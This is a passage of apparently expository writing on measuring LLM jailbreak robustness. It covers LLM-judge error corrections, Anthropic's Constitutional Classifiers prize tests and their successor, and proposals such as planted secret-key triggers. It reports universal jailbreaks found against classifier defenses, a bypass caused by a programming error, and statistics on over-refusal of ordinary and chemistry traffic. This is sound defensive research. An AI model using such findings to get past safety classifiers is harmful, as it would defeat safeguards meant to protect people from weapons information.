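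Gao suggests multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. In this example, that gives 20% × 0.835, or about 17%, which is still more than three times the true rate. The precision of 83.5% applies to a set in which 45% of outputs are harmful. When only 5% are harmful, the same judge's precision is about 24%. Solving the formula for p gives a better correction,

p = (R − f)/(r − f),

which recovers the 5%. But it assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on a new attack's outputs, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that accuracy varied with the attack and the model. It is safer to have people label some of the flagged outputs from the test itself, though this doesn't reveal how many harmful outputs the judge missed.

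Repeated attempts make a judge's false positives a bigger problem. If an attack produces ten harmless answers to a request and the judge wrongly flags each with an independent probability of 16%, the chance that it flags at least one is about 82%. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that could draw up to 10,000 answers per request had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for the judge's precision.

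A judge can also make a defense look better than it is. Rando and colleagues point out that an output filter similar to the judge will get a nearly perfect score, because it blocks the answers that the judge would have flagged. Harmful answers that both miss get through without lowering the score.

### Constitutional Classifiers

A tester can avoid a general definition of harm by choosing specific questions that the model must not answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a large test in which Anthropic did this. The defense being tested has two classifiers, one that checks the prompt and one that checks the answer as the model writes it. Both are trained on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what content is allowed or forbidden.

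The company was mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field. Someone without expertise who wanted to make a weapon would need reliable, detailed answers about many steps, so a single leaked answer would be much less useful. The test used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers scored attempts with a rubric, as follows:

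1. Collect answers to each question from a version of the model without safety training.
2. Have a language model list the key information that these answers usually contain.
3. Have another model count how many of these points an attacker's answer covers.
4. Count the question as answered if the score is at least half the average for the model without safeguards.

If the unguarded answers covered eight points on average, an attacker's answer would need to cover four. An empty answer scores close to zero even if it contains no refusal.

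Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak and invited 405 people to try, of whom about 183 took an active part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the unguarded model's detail, though nine contained more than six such answers. When answers had to match the unguarded model's detail, no report contained more than five, and no participant got more than six across all their reports.

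The rubric was the weakest part of the test. Many of the best-scoring answers were long and full of tangential details, and Sharma and colleagues think they were much less useful than their scores suggest. One apparent universal jailbreak resulted from a programming error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. An attacker could have exploited that error, which is a reason to test the whole system and not only the classifiers.

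Sharma and colleagues also illustrate the risk with an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step of a process. If ten steps all need detailed answers, the chance of getting every one is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult, but the questions varied in difficulty. The hardest was answered in four reports and the easiest in more than 30, so a process made up of easy steps would be much less well protected.

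### The price in refusals

A robustness figure means little without the refusal rate. The system that withstood this test refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, whereas the bird-or-bicycle contest would have let defenses abstain on at most 20% of ordinary pictures.

Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper system with a different constitution, limited to chemical weapons. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, it blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. But the thousands of hours of human testing support the robustness of only the earlier system, which was too restrictive to release. The newer system was tested with automated attacks, which may be weaker than human ones.

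A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had people test four practical systems using eight questions. The first system is a newer implementation of the 2025 design. The second judges each answer together with its prompt. The third sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more compute. The fourth does its first check with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the protected model's own activations. The paper counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with half the unguarded model's detail.

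| System | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Added computation, relative to first system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Answer judged with its prompt | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Two stages with probe | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Participants broke the 2025 design with four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight questions at half detail. By their own estimates, this took an average of 27 hours' work. The new implementation refused far less traffic than the prototype's 44%, so their success does not contradict the earlier result, but it shows that the earlier result did not carry over to a version people could use.

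Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no attack got the system to answer all eight questions at half detail. The improvement in robustness is less certain than the table suggests, and much less clear than the savings in computation, because it is based on a single vulnerability. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. If they occurred independently, there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none.

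In the prize contest for the third system, no jailbreak got the system to answer every question in about as much detail as the unguarded model. Experts outside the contest then found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and substantial effort. Cunningham and colleagues report no universal jailbreak of the final system, but they all work for the company that built it.

An average refusal rate of 0.05% is one exchange in 2,000, but some users are refused more often than others. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals for harmless chemistry questions, and the probe that Cunningham and colleagues tested flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did. A chemist may therefore find the system much more restrictive than the average suggests.

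Successful jailbreaks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two attacks on the 2025 design reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The difference suggests that attackers could find other jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

### The case for simpler objectives

In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) urge researchers to work on tasks where success is easy to check. Adaptive testing, in which attackers tailor their attacks to a particular defense, has overturned robustness claims for more than 50 published defenses. Schwinn and colleagues expect fewer such corrections for language models, because the tests take more resources and the available attacks are weak, so they think it is more important to get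 the measurements right from the start.

One proposal is to test whether an attack can make a model use slurs, which a program can detect far more reliably than harm in general. Another is to train a model to keep a key secret unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. The tester then knows that a successful prompt exists and can check for the key without a judge. A third is to score different harms separately. HarmBench, for example, includes copyright violations, but some models were never trained to avoid reproducing existing text, so a combined score doesn't separate weak defenses from different design choices. A fourth is to prefer open models to commercial ones, which companies can change without notice.

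These tasks make the output easier to judge but still allow any prompt, whereas a perturbation budget limits the input. But the main argument for small budgets, that any attack within the budget is also available to an unrestricted attacker, doesn't apply to these tasks. A prompt that makes a model use a slur doesn't show that the model will explain how to make a weapon, and a model that resists prompts for slurs may still give weapon instructions. As an extreme example, Chouldechova and colleagues describe a test that defines failure as any response containing the word "hibiscus", which would be perfectly precise but have nothing to do with safety.

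Schwinn and colleagues accept that simple tasks may widen the gap between research and real threats. They mention image defenses that resisted small pixel changes but failed when the colors changed, and weaknesses in language models that people found after automatic attacks had missed them. Real attackers also face filters and monitoring around the model. Defenders can filter a language model's answers, an advantage that image classifiers never had, but a test of the model alone leaves this out.

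Broad tests reflect the real threat but make progress hard to recognize. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack, yet most can still produce harmful answers under attack, and nobody can reliably measure the worst case. They too recommend formal, well-defined tasks for research meant to improve understanding, and they defend loosely defined tests mainly when the potential harm is clear and immediate. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Olsson made a similar distinction between research problems and real threats in 2019.

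The best test depends on the decision it will inform. A company that wants to release a model needs to know whether people can get weapons instructions from it, and a test with a secret key can't show that. Someone comparing two search algorithms would gain little from using a rubric about weapons, and it would add the judge's errors to the result.

The secret key could also make the broad tests more informative. Before attacking a real safeguard, testers could run the same search on a model with a planted trigger. If the search misses the trigger, its failure to break the real safeguard is weak evidence of safety. The trigger would have to be about as hard to find as a real jailbreak. No search would find a trigger like the factors of RSA-2048, so missing it wouldn't show that the search was weak.
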